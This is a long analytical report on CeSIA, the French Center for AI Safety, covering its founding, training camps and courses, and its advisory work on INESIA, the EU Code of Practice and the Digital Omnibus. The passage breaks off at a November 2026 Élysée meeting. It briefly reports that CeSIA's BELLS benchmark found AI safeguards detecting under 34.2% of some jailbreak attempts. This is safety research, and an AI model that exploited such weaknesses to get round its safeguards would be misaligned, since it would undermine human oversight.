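# CeSIA's strategy for AI safety in France and Europe

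## What CeSIA is and the argument it was founded on

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, is a Paris non-profit that works to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. AI safety is the study of how increasingly capable AI systems could cause large-scale harm, whether through misuse or because humans lose control of them, and how to prevent it. CeSIA does some technical research, but it mostly trains people to work on AI safety, advises French and European institutions, and tries to win public support for limits on AI in a country whose government has wanted to speed up the technology.

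### Origins

CeSIA grew out of the AI unit of EffiSciences, a French association of students and researchers that began in January 2022 and also worked on biological risks and climate change. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet wrote in *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (2023) that the unit mostly taught, through courses, hackathons and training camps. It planned to keep to research "for the time being" and leave it to other organisations to promote concrete governance measures, though the same post announced more governance work for the coming year and an ambition to speak in the French media. Within a year, the unit's leaders were setting up an organisation to work on governance and speak in the media.

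Charbel-Raphaël Segerie ran the unit from 2022 to 2024, then co-founded CeSIA and became its executive director, according to Segerie's CV (2026). The OECD's profile *Alexandre Variengien* lists Variengien, who had researched the inner workings of language models, as co-founder and head of research. In a 2024 appeal on the funding site Manifund, CeSIA listed three more people: Florent Berthet, then executive director of EffiSciences, for operations; Manuel Bimich for strategy; and Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, as part-time scientific director.

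CeSIA has given two founding dates. In its launch post on the forum LessWrong in late 2024, CeSIA wrote that the team created the organisation in March 2024. According to the Manifund appeal, EffiSciences established the centre in May. Most likely, the team began work in March and EffiSciences made the centre official in May, but neither text explains the gap. CeSIA did not become legally independent on either date. Under the appeal, Berthet told a would-be donor that EffiSciences was still CeSIA's legal structure, pending CeSIA's registration as a separate non-profit.

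### France before the Paris summit

The new organisation faced a government that had just received advice to invest heavily in AI. In September 2023 Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had announced an Artificial Intelligence Commission, co-chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure (ENS). According to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, they submitted 25 proposals to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024) describes AI as "a range of digital tools that are already ubiquitous in our society". The newsletter Dr. AI puts the plan's cost at €5 billion of public money a year for five years. It also lists a proposal for a World AI Organization to evaluate and oversee AI systems, so the commission did propose some oversight.

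The commission's report offered little to people worried about more capable future systems. *Introduction to French AI Policy* (2024), by a writer who had worked with the government on AI governance since January of that year, called the report "overly dismissive of AI risks" and objected that the commission treated present capabilities as fixed. By the summer, PauseAI France, a group then setting itself up as a governance non-profit, was preparing a counter-report, which one of its members announced in a comment under that post. Neither CeSIA's appeal nor its launch post lists any role in the counter-report or gives any sign that CeSIA backed it.

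France had also been a difficult partner in the negotiations over the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. CeSIA wrote of "significant reservations" on the French side. Mistral, the Paris company that builds large language models, lobbied to remove the rules on general AI systems from the Act, according to *Introduction to French AI Policy*. Meta, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face and OpenAI all had research centres or offices in the country. The French state championed open models, which anyone can download and run. CeSIA worried that a developer has few ways to control a model once it is released, so dangerous future models could spread to many misusers at once, or even copy themselves without human help.

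Britain held the first international meeting on AI safety in November 2023. France took on the one planned for February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit and made Bouverot its main organiser. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the French widened the event to about 100 countries and hung banners reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They gave little room to the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report. The programme also included no follow-up from the companies that had promised, at the previous summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks. Macron called for France and Europe to accelerate and announced €109 billion of private investment in France, a figure cited again in a hearing at the Assemblée nationale a month later.

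The government did give safety some attention. Days before the summit it announced INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, but it treated evaluation as a way to support adoption. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, justified the institute as a way to create trust, and InDiplomacy reported that the minister, Clara Chappaz, wanted it to let people "use AI in confidence".

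### The founding argument

In its launch post, CeSIA gives a theory of change, an account of how its activities should lead, step by step, to the result it wants. The following premises roughly summarize it.

1. Most developers, policymakers and citizens do not know about the potentially catastrophic risks of AI, and their lack of understanding will hold back whatever technical fixes researchers find.
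2. AI safety is at root a coordination problem.
3. Awareness and engagement on several fronts will therefore lead developers to adopt good practice and governments to regulate effectively.
4. France has enough weight in AI and in European politics for a change there to matter elsewhere.

CeSIA's activities follow from this argument. It works on education, at first through university teaching and the ML4Good training camps, to attract talented people and give them the skills to work on safety. It works on governance because it believes officials who deal directly with experts understand the risks better and make more informed decisions. It does public outreach because it sees policymakers as "often swayed by societal narratives" and by the worries of their families and colleagues, and so expects a better-informed public to change what they pay attention to.

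The reason for technical research is less obvious. CeSIA wanted it to supply "new narratives" for discussions of risk. Its main project, a benchmark called BELLS, tests the safeguards that companies put around language models, such as filters meant to catch attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Every safeguard tested did badly on at least one set of such attempts, with detection rates falling below 34.2%. CeSIA's lesson for policymakers was that evaluations and safeguards "are not ready yet". It preferred this sort of concrete failure to theoretical arguments about what an AI might come to want. So BELLS could succeed by CeSIA's standard without making any system safer, provided officials drew the right conclusion from it. (CeSIA also explored whether engineers could build general AI as plain readable code, which would be a direct technical contribution, but it called that work very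 exploratory.)

The activities should also support one another. Teaching brings in recruits and volunteers. Research gives the policy staff practical knowledge and gives public institutions a reason to meet them. Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, commented on the Manifund appeal that he doubted such a small, new organisation should attempt advocacy, research and field-building at once. This was a fair concern, given that the appeal budgeted $338,000 for a year, including $212,000 for salaries. Berthet agreed that CeSIA might have to narrow its focus, but answered that more than 15 volunteers gave it extra capacity and that trying several approaches would show which to drop. This answer is reasonable only if someone compares how well the approaches work.

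### What would have to be true

The opening premise is that understanding is scarcer than solutions. CeSIA's own benchmark, BELLS, is some evidence against this. If existing safeguards fail as badly as they did in BELLS, even a perfectly informed minister could not get companies to install reliable ones, because nobody could supply them. Governments might still need understanding to fund the missing research or to delay a release until that research is done. But the premise would be wrong as stated if governments began demanding protections that engineers could not deliver.

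Whether the step from "coordination problem" to "awareness" works depends on the kind of problem. Suppose two developers can each be careful or race. If both are careful, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, the careful one gets 0. If the racer gets 2, each developer does best by being careful when the other is careful, so they only need good reason to trust each other, which shared knowledge of the danger can help provide. If the racer gets 4, racing is better whatever the other developer does, and both can understand this perfectly and still race. A rule that penalized racing by more than one point would make being careful the better choice. Awareness alone would not, unless it convinced the racer that winning is itself dangerous and so lowered the 4 to below 3.

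The launch post mentions both good practice and regulation but does not specify which game it means. CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006. We're hiring* (2026) clearly describes the second. It asks for binding commitments in place of voluntary ones, so that no company "has to choose between caution and survival". Some developers state the danger frankly and keep racing, which is evidence for that reading and against relying on awareness.

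The assumption most open to doubt is that officials, once informed, will act against a national growth policy. In mid-2024, *Introduction to French AI Policy* said that the French government was open to the safety case but that "barely anybody" had put it. This seems too generous to the government, because Institut Montaigne, which the same post ranks among the most influential think tanks in France, had already done so in 2023. Its report *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* called the accelerating development of AI a major and growing security issue and compared the technology to nuclear power in its capacity for misuse. The government's commission reported in March 2024 along the lines described above.

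Parliament's joint science office also took up generative AI, in July 2023, and heard the commission's co-chairs in March 2024, according to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). The summary of its report, which the Sénat published in late 2024 after the legislators had spent more than a year on the question, opens with the remark that the subject feeds "angoisses irrationnelles" (irrational anxieties) as much as inflated expectations. One sentence about public anxiety does not show that they rejected the case for catastrophic risk, and a think tank's note is much less than the repeated personal contact that CeSIA had in mind. Still, both cases suggest that French officials could hear about the risks and weigh them differently.

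CeSIA knew this could happen. Its Manifund appeal listed resistance from policymakers and AI companies, "due to ideological differences or bad economic incentives", first among the likely causes of failure. The strongest evidence against the assumption would be an official who can state the risk argument accurately and still supports looser rules. The European Commission later came close to that. It had drafted the AI Act and could hardly have been unaware of the argument, yet it announced a substantial easing of the rules. CeSIA complained in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* that the changes would let AI providers exempt their own systems.

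A weaker version of the assumption, that officials may accept safety measures that look good for growth, is easier to defend. The French government did so when it presented evaluation as a source of trust. That can produce institutes and tests, but the difficulty comes when a test shows that a French model is dangerous and someone has to decide whether to withhold it from release.

Public outreach faces a similar gap between opinion and action. In an OpinionWay poll commissioned by CeSIA, 8% of French respondents wanted to accelerate AI development and 42% wanted to pause it or slow it significantly. CeSIA sees the gap between these figures and official policy as an opportunity. The gap is also a reason to doubt that public ignorance was the main obstacle, since the public was already more cautious than the state. It remains untested whether people who favour slowing down care enough about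 it for politicians to notice.

The companies that give France influence over AI also give its government a reason to resist rules. CeSIA needs France to keep that influence if the government changes its position. The AI Act also passed, with duties for the makers of general-purpose AI, despite French reservations. If France could not stop those rules, it might not be able to secure stronger ones even if its government wanted them. France's role as summit host was a better argument for working in Paris, but it lasted only until February 2025.

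### Counterfactual impact

CeSIA said that it would choose projects by their counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. For example, its university course was the only accredited course in France on the safety of general-purpose AI. Students would otherwise have had no such course, so CeSIA could claim the whole effect. If another lecturer had been about to start one a year later, CeSIA could have claimed only the effect of having the course a year earlier.

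CeSIA's influence on the national evaluation centre is harder to judge. In January 2024, before CeSIA existed, Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* called for a French AI authority, and the government announced an evaluation centre that May. CeSIA can take credit for any changes its advice made to the centre's design, but not for the decision to create it.

Other French groups might also have done part of the same work if CeSIA had stayed out of policy. Siméon Campos, a co-founder of EffiSciences, runs SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk (Singapore Conference on AI, *Siméon Campos*, 2025). Tom David heads the GPAI Policy Lab and co-founded PRISM Eval, which tests advanced models (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Tom David*). But Campos and David both helped with the 2023 post on the EffiSciences unit, so some of the competition comes from the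 same small circle of people.

The unit had tried to quantify this. Dana and colleagues estimated how much full-time work on AI safety each programme would add in the following months that would not have happened otherwise. After two ML4Good camps, 16 of 36 participants were highly involved, and the unit credited itself with 7.4 full-time equivalents, or 3.7 per camp. The unit made these estimates itself, without a comparison group.

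At its launch CeSIA promised further articles on how it reasons about counterfactuals and evaluates its projects quantitatively. It appears to have published none by December 2026. Segerie's CV mostly measures achievements by their reach, such as a training camp repeated more than 20 times, a video with four million views and 11 citations in a consultation report for the Paris summit. It gives no estimate for any of them of what would have happened without CeSIA.

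## Training people and the move from education to policy

Teaching is the oldest part of CeSIA's work and the only part for which its founders have published figures on what participants did afterwards. Those figures help assess both the training and CeSIA's later decision to put most of its effort into other work.

### The training route

Students usually first encounter AI safety at a talk or a small event. By mid-2023 the EffiSciences unit had given introductory talks to 250 students, about ten of whom were still in touch. Dana and colleagues concluded that getting people involved seemed to take one-to-one contact. A weekly Friday meeting at ENS Ulm, with a talk, a discussion and time to work together, did better and grew from a couple of people to about 15. At the end of 2024 CeSIA was still holding roughly one small event a week, at ENS Ulm or online.

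The next step is the Turing Seminar, the accredited course that Segerie teaches at ENS Ulm and in the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay. In 2023 it ran for ten two-hour sessions, which covered what AI systems could do, then how they might cause harm, and finally methods for looking inside neural networks. Forty students attended in the first year, and enrolment was 100 master's students according to a later appeal for textbook funding on Manifund.

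The course drew few students into AI safety. Five of the first 40 wanted further training afterwards, and two were going to teach the course the next year. Dana and colleagues attributed this partly to the job market, since many of the best students wanted an internship in France and could find none in AI safety. The group still valued the course because it gave them standing with the universities.

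ML4Good is a residential camp. In 2023, each camp brought two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees to a house in the countryside for ten days. At first the trainees programmed for about seven hours a day, until they could build a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) from scratch. They spent the evenings on readings and talks about AI risk. A later participant wrote in *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp* that most days ran from 9am to 9pm. The organisers kept the camp short because they thought getting people started in the field mattered more than teaching them a lot of machine learning.

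| Activity, up to mid-2023 | Students | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory talks | 250 | about 10 still in contact |
| EffiSciences' own hackathons | 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Turing Seminar | 40 | 5 looking for further training |
| ML4Good camps | 36 | 16 highly involved |

The camps did best partly because people who give up ten days for a camp are already keener than people who drop in on a talk. Some campers may also have first heard of the subject at a talk, and the table would still list them under the camp.

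By 2025, each ML4Good camp drew 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places, according to Carolina Oliveira, then one of its two full-time staff, in an interview with Gergő Gaspar. The organisers interviewed about 40 applicants for 15 minutes each and chose mainly on motivation and plans. An average camp cost about €30,000, or €1,500 a place, compared with about €900 a place in 2023. Oliveira thought the camps had probably cost more before ML4Good had full-time staff. This seems inconsistent with the 2023 figure, unless the earlier camps relied on unpaid work.

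The AI Safety Atlas is a textbook that grew out of the seminar. Most AI safety courses assigned separate blog posts and papers, each of which assumed knowledge from others. Segerie, Markov Grey and their co-authors instead wrote one continuous text, which had nine chapters and more than 600 pages by 2025. In Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, a 2025 funding appeal, the team counted over 400 student users and said adoption was largely organic. But about 250 of those students were at ML4Good and about 100 at the two ENS schools, so roughly three-quarters were on programmes that Segerie had founded or taught. Later figures in AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* put that share at about half, mostly because an outside programme, AI Safety Collab, had grown to more than 300 students.

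After the course, the camp or the book, trainees needed a research project or a job, and there were fewer openings at this stage. In late 2022 the unit set up four groups of five students to work on projects by themselves. The remote groups soon stopped meeting, some participants gave up, and nobody asked for the help on offer. EffiSciences also looked for mentors to supervise one to three students for an hour or two a week over about three months. Other trainees volunteered at CeSIA.

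### What the results can show

By mid-2023 the unit had reached 700 students, 30 of whom were turning towards careers in AI safety. In its 2024 appeal, CeSIA reported more than 1,000 students and more than 30 people turning towards such careers. The career figure may not have been updated, but if it was, reaching at least 300 more students seems to have led very few more people towards the field.

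CeSIA's recent claims are much larger. *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, its December 2025 funding request, described ML4Good as a talent pipeline for about 200 people a year. According to Segerie's CV, 98% of participants recommend the camp, and "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good.

The last of these claims, that there were "hundreds" of career changes, is plausible if it includes people who became involved in some way, but doubtful if it counts only people who changed jobs. About 20 camps had been held by then, with 20 people each, making about 400 alumni. If the career changes came mainly from the camps, about half of the alumni would have had to change career to reach even 200. In 2023, 44% of campers were "highly involved", but the unit's definition of involvement included writing blog posts or leading discussion groups.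 Across all its activities, the unit counted 43 highly engaged people, whose time added up to only 23 full-time posts.

The recommendation rate measures satisfaction. A participant can enjoy a free, sociable week of teaching and recommend it to friends without changing jobs afterwards.

The list of employers is better evidence, because it shows that some alumni reached places where they could affect AI policy or research. It includes the EU AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose AI, as well as Mistral and LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's organisation. The CV does not give the number of alumni at each or their job titles, so those at Mistral may not work on safety. It also has no comparison group of similar people who did not attend.

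A comparison group is important here because ML4Good selects people for their motivation. When ML4Good (2026) advertised that year's European camps, it asked for people who had already taken a first step, such as a course. Many of them might have entered the field even without a camp. Suppose that 9 of 20 campers later work on AI safety, and so do 6 of 20 applicants whom the organisers interviewed and rejected. The camp then adds about 3 people to the field, at €10,000 each, whereas counting alumni would give 9 people at about €3,300 each. Even 3 would be too high, since the organisers presumably accepted the more motivated half. ML4Good could easily make this comparison because it already knows whom it rejected.

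Participants agree to fill in surveys after the camp, but neither ML4Good nor EffiSciences seems to have published a follow-up study since the unit's own assessment in 2023. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a September 2026 audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. In 2024, MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, and people who had left the field were probably less likely to answer.

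Some evidence supports the general idea that teaching students changes their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a funder's 2023 survey in which 25% of 329 respondents named a university group among the four biggest influences on them. This evidence is also self-reported, and people cannot reliably judge what they would otherwise have done.

Nobody seems to have counted how many trainees stay in France. The unit decided in 2023 to run camps in English and open them to foreign applicants. An Indian project manager living in Germany, for example, wrote *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May*. A 2024 camp in Brazil helped to start or revive four AI safety groups in Latin America, which helps the field but not France directly. Alumni have also joined French organisations, including SaferAI, the GPAI Policy Lab and CeSIA itself. But French students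 who wanted to do safety research in 2023 had good reason to leave because there were so few internships. The case that the training helped AI safety in general is stronger than the case that it built up expertise in France.

### From education to policy

CeSIA's own documents date its move to policy fairly well. In its 2024 appeal, CeSIA wrote that public advocacy had not been a priority before but would be "one of our core activities moving forward". The launch post, which Segerie published on 20 December 2024, describes the centre's history as education first, then technical research and "finally" policy advocacy. Apart from the older teaching, CeSIA had done most of the work described in the post during the previous six months.

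ML4Good became a separate organisation at about the same time. Until then it had been a loose international network whose members organised camps one by one. In an early 2025 job advertisement, *Governance Curriculum Developer and Lead Instructor*, ML4Good said it wanted full-time staff and longer-term funding. Segerie stayed on to help supervise the curriculum.

The training then turned towards policy. The advertised role involved replacing about 40% of the technical course with material on governance, communication and strategy, including practice in drafting standards and speaking to the media. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* (2025) invited people without technical knowledge to a camp that July. By 2026, two of the four European camps on offer were about governance and strategy.

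In September 2025 CeSIA and two partners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for an international agreement on what AI must never do or be used for. Segerie's 2026 CV divides the centre's work into French, European and international tracks. None of them is training, although Segerie still teaches the seminar and directs the Atlas. In its newsletter, CeSIA was still introducing itself as an organisation devoted to training, research and information when the European Commission announced that it would ease its AI rules.

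CeSIA stated its new direction most clearly in *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* (May 2026), the recruitment post that compares AI with banking before the financial crisis. CeSIA gave itself 18 months, until about November 2027, to "build the institutional capacity to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones". This aim is softer than getting binding commitments by that date, and it will be harder to tell whether CeSIA has met it. The centre advertised for a head of policy analysis, someone to run communications and an operations associate, but not for a teacher.

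No single document explains the shift, but two reasons are plausible. Training more students would achieve little while there were few places for them to go, and Dana and colleagues had already called the existing routes into research "clogged" in 2023. The Paris summit and the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the AI Act, also had dates that a small group could not postpone.

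Time was probably the main reason for the move to policy. A student may need years to become influential, and CeSIA argued in its December 2025 request that the diplomatic meetings of 2026 might be the last chance to agree on rules before AI capabilities outpaced them. The same worry affected the camps. Oliveira told Gaspar that ML4Good's board wanted people who could contribute right away, so ML4Good was recruiting more professionals. The move was sensible if CeSIA is right about the timing, but if dangerous systems take longer to arrive, training students will have been worth more than CeSIA assumed.

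### Budgets and staff

CeSIA's 2024 budget of $338,000 already included little for teaching. It had no line for the camps or the course, though some of the salaried staff taught. Salaries made up 63% of the budget, the equivalent of six full-time posts, and general expenses such as offices, travel and computing made up $52,000 (15%). The remaining $74,000 (22%) was for programmes, with $50,000 for research grants and internships and $24,000 for talks, round tables and workshops. The internships addressed the shortage of first jobs.

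Much of the training had other funding. Longterm Wiki's *EffiSciences — Existential Risk Programs* (2023) records a $205,000 grant to EffiSciences from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, for student projects on AI and other risks. Open Philanthropy also recommended £114,504 for ML4Good, enough for four or five average camps, in its *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps* (2025). The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme funded some camps too. CeSIA's own named funders were private and included Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effektiv Spenden.

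In December 2025 CeSIA asked donors on Manifund for at least $150,000 to spend on diplomacy in the first half of 2026. It estimated that a full year would cost about $400,000, which is 18% more than its entire 2024 budget. The money would pay for the two people leading the work, trips to the United Nations in New York and Geneva, a workshop with AI companies and advice from professional lobbyists.

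Nine days before the request closed, nobody had pledged anything. CeSIA also reported that Longview, which advises major donors on where to give, had recommended it for $2 million over two years, or about three times its 2024 budget each year. CeSIA said it had received none of that money. It appears not to have announced the outcome of either request, but the three vacancies in May 2026 suggest that it had found, or expected to find, funding.

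CeSIA's staff did not grow in line with its plans. It had eight employees and three freelancers at the end of 2024, and Segerie's 2026 CV describes a team of seven.

### Whether CeSIA narrowed its work

In 2024, Neel Nanda doubted that such a small group could do so much at once. Berthet replied by defending each activity separately. After two years of field-building, the team knew how much time it took. The research needed only a few technical people and could shrink to a few benchmarks. Public outreach had about half a staff position and three or four volunteers, and Berthet expected to know within weeks which methods worked. The team had not yet begun policy advocacy proper.

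CeSIA's later choices only partly addressed Nanda's concern. After handing over ML4Good, the centre no longer had to organise its camps, which took a lot of work. But it then spread its policy work across national, European and global institutions, with a team no larger than before. There is also little sign that CeSIA compared its activities before deciding which to drop, as Berthet had suggested. ML4Good came first in the only ranking its founders published, from 2023.

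The transfer may still have been right. ML4Good had run 11 camps by early 2025 and planned 12 more for that year, which CeSIA could hardly have managed alongside the summit and the Code of Practice. Oliveira had no complaints about funding. Finding motivated people outside the circles ML4Good already reached was harder, so extra money from CeSIA might not have produced many more good trainees.

CeSIA gave up some things by moving to policy. ML4Good offers campers little follow-up beyond occasional meetups and updates, so a promising French trainee no longer has an obvious next step at CeSIA. The centre also lost a quick source of feedback. Camp organisers can ask 20 people what they are doing six months later, but a United Nations resolution either passes or fails, and for many reasons besides CeSIA's efforts.

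At the 2025 average, $400,000 would pay for about 11 camps. By the unit's 2023 estimate of 3.7 full-time equivalents per camp, they would add the equivalent of about 40 people working full-time on AI safety. That estimate is probably much too high, but even a tenth of it would be four people. To be the better choice, a year of diplomacy has to be worth more than that, and it easily would be if it made a binding agreement on AI even slightly more likely.

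## Advising French and European institutions

CeSIA's founders assumed that officials who deal directly with experts make better decisions about AI. Its policy work since 2024 is the main test of that assumption, but the results are hard to judge because officials seldom reveal which meetings changed their minds.

### From technical work to a formal role

CeSIA's policy work has followed a fairly consistent sequence. It starts with technical research, so that the staff can offer officials more than an opinion. CeSIA meant BELLS, its benchmark of AI safeguards, to give it this technical credibility, and the OECD included BELLS in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The staff then meet officials at round tables and briefings to explain the risks in person. After that, they answer official consultations, and when an institution is drafting rules, they send wording that the drafters can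 copy. Finally, CeSIA takes a formal role and does part of an institution's work itself.

Officials may respond to CeSIA's advice by giving it access, citing it, adopting its wording or changing a decision. Access, citations and wording are useful only if they eventually change what somebody does. A testing laboratory could invite CeSIA to a meeting, cite its submission and copy a sentence from it into a strategy document, but still test the same models it would have tested without CeSIA's advice. Most of the results CeSIA reports are access and citations.

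A shortage of experienced policy staff may have held CeSIA back, in addition to the resistance it had expected from policymakers and companies. In May 2026, it was still advertising for a head of policy analysis.

### Round tables and the Paris summit

CeSIA met many of its contacts through the Turing Dialogues, a series of round tables on the future of AI. In its launch post, CeSIA listed the OECD, Mistral, the software organisation Mozilla and the Montreal research institute Mila among the participants. French public bodies also took part, including the data protection authority CNIL, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing. CeSIA's staff gave talks on AI risks at the headquarters of many of these organisations. In early 2025 the Dialogues were an official side event of the AI Action Summit.

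This was impressive access for an organisation less than a year old. The briefings are better evidence of interest than the round tables, which officials can attend out of courtesy, because a briefing takes up the institution's time.

CeSIA also answered the summit's expert consultation, and counted 11 citations of its contribution in the final report to the organisers. This number is hard to interpret because CeSIA did not say how often the report cited other contributors, or on which points it cited CeSIA. The citations seem to have had little effect on the agenda, since the organisers left little room for safety.

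CeSIA had more control over its own events. In late 2024 it co-organised a symposium with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Dan Nechita, who had worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament. CeSIA reported "unanimous interest" among the panel in red lines for AI. But Bengio and Russell already favoured strict limits, so their agreement is little evidence of what officials thought.

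On 11 February 2025, during the summit, CeSIA and Sorbonne University held an hour-long event on how national AI safety institutes could help governments agree on the main risks, according to CeSIA's registration form. This was probably the official side event that Segerie's CV lists with the research centre GovAI, the model evaluator METR and the United Nations. The event was timely because France had announced its own institute 11 days earlier.

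Segerie also gave two presentations at the French Senate, at least one in front of the minister for AI. The CV does not specify whether these were committee hearings, which carry more weight than the conferences senators also host in the building.

Segerie's CV gives his title as "OECD AI Expert", but his OECD profile lists him as a "ONE AI Observer". ONE AI is the OECD's network of AI experts, and the difference between the two titles may be small in practice. CeSIA has also continued to hold events, including a round table for policymakers and diplomats organised with Sciences Po, a Paris university that trains many French officials.

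### INESIA

In late 2024 CeSIA said it was advising the government on a national body for AI evaluation. CeSIA had close links with LNE and expected LNE to set the body up. The government gave that job to others. InDiplomacy reported that the resulting body, INESIA, is led by the SGDSN (the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security) and the DGE (the directorate for enterprise). LNE is only one of the members. Either the plan changed late or CeSIA had misread it.

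INESIA's remit covers research, AI evaluation and cooperation with similar institutes abroad. The government formed it from existing national bodies, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). In its 2024 call for a French AI authority, Institut Montaigne had proposed almost exactly this as a first step.

France also had international reasons to act. At the 2023 summit in Britain, it joined 27 other countries in committing to identify and evaluate AI risks. Britain and the United States soon began evaluating AI for threats to national security. InDiplomacy's account of INESIA does not mention CeSIA, and CeSIA does not appear to have identified anything about the institute that its advice changed.

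InDiplomacy gives no budget or staff numbers for INESIA. It describes only one early contribution, a modest one in which France supplied datasets for testing models on cybersecurity in a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain.

In September 2026, Inria, the national computer science institute, launched a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) presents it as part of France 2030, the state's investment plan, and mentions neither INESIA nor CeSIA. The programme supports CeSIA's aims but may weaken its position, because officials pay less attention to a small group's benchmark once a national institute has millions of euros to develop its own.

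### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in several rounds, taking written comments and holding working groups and workshops after each draft. This process suited a small organisation, because its comments went directly to the people writing the text. The third draft had two commitments for all providers and 16 on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The 16 applied only to models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm.

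According to Segerie's CV, CeSIA contributed to all three rounds and the drafters included its recommendations "verbatim in the final draft", which is the CV's most specific claim of influence. CeSIA does not appear to have published its submissions or identified the passages, so outsiders cannot check this claim. "Final draft" could also mean either the third draft of March 2025 or the finished Code of that July. The experts cut the safety commitments from 16 to 10 between the two, so text that was in the March draft could have been removed by July.

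A claim to have influenced the drafts needs more evidence than a change in the text. The early drafts treated violations of fundamental rights as a core systemic risk, but in the third draft the experts moved them to a secondary category, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explained in *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*. The experts reasoned that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer does not know about, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible. Anyone can see the change and the reason for it, but close to a thousand participants could comment, so it is hard to tell who persuaded the experts.

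A passage in the finished Code could be credited to CeSIA only if it was missing from an earlier draft, appeared in the same words in a dated CeSIA submission, and had not been proposed by anyone else. CeSIA could settle much of this by publishing its submissions.

The content of the passage would matter too. A borrowed definition might only make a clause clearer, whereas a borrowed requirement for outside testing could change what a company does before it releases a model. The final Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

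### Evaluating manipulation for the AI Office

The final Code names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. According to Segerie's CV, CeSIA belongs to a consortium that will evaluate manipulation for the EU AI Office from 2026 to 2028, with a focus on risk modelling. The other members are Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp.

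Risk modelling means working out how something an AI model can do might lead to harm. For example, a test might show that a chatbot changes the minds of 5 in 100 people who talk to it about an election. A risk model would also estimate how many voters someone could reach with it, how long the effect lasts and whether other campaigns would cancel it out. The same test result could be alarming or trivial depending on those estimates.

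Of all CeSIA's policy work, this role could most clearly change a decision. If the evaluators find a serious risk, the AI Office can require the company to reduce it. A case in which the Office did so because of the consortium's work would be good evidence of influence, although four organisations would share the credit and the Office would have made the decision.

CeSIA continues to campaign, and in *Attachez vos ceintures*, a newsletter from mid-2026, it defended the AI Act shortly before the Commission gained the power to impose penalties on makers of general-purpose AI. It pointed out that the Act did not exist when ChatGPT came out and so could not have caused Europe's lag in AI. It also argued that the Act requires nothing of users and that its obligations fall on only a handful of leading providers. That is roughly true of the strictest rules for general-purpose models, but the Act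 also gives duties to companies that use high-risk systems.

An organisation can campaign for a law and still test products fairly under it, but a company that did badly in a test could cite CeSIA's campaigning to dispute the result. CeSIA might also hesitate to criticise the Commission while working for it. Segerie's CV lists both roles, with no explanation of how CeSIA keeps them separate. The involvement of CeSIA's partners provides some protection, but a published rule would be better, such as one barring staff from campaigning about a company whose model they are testing.

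### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It would postpone them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. At a summit in Berlin the day before the proposal, France and Germany had asked for a one-year delay.

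CeSIA criticised the package in its newsletter as weakening the rules under the pretext of administrative simplification. Despite its access in Paris, it did not persuade the government, and industry pressure probably explains the French position. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, had called for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. CeSIA had expected this kind of resistance.

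The defeat was smaller than it looks because the high-risk rules mainly deal with harms such as unfair treatment and faulty products. CeSIA is more concerned with the most capable general-purpose models, and the duties for those models had applied since August 2025. Still, nothing suggests that CeSIA's advice kept those duties in place.

### The Élysée meeting of November 2026

The French government changed its tone on AI safety in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, France did not sign a call by the leaders of more than 20 countries for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. But on 14 October, President Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*. Parliament was slower to act, and the Assemblée nationale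 had still not debated a cybersecurity law in full session nearly two years after the EU's deadline for it.

On 9 November Macron held a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée, the presidential palace. According to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), it brought together:

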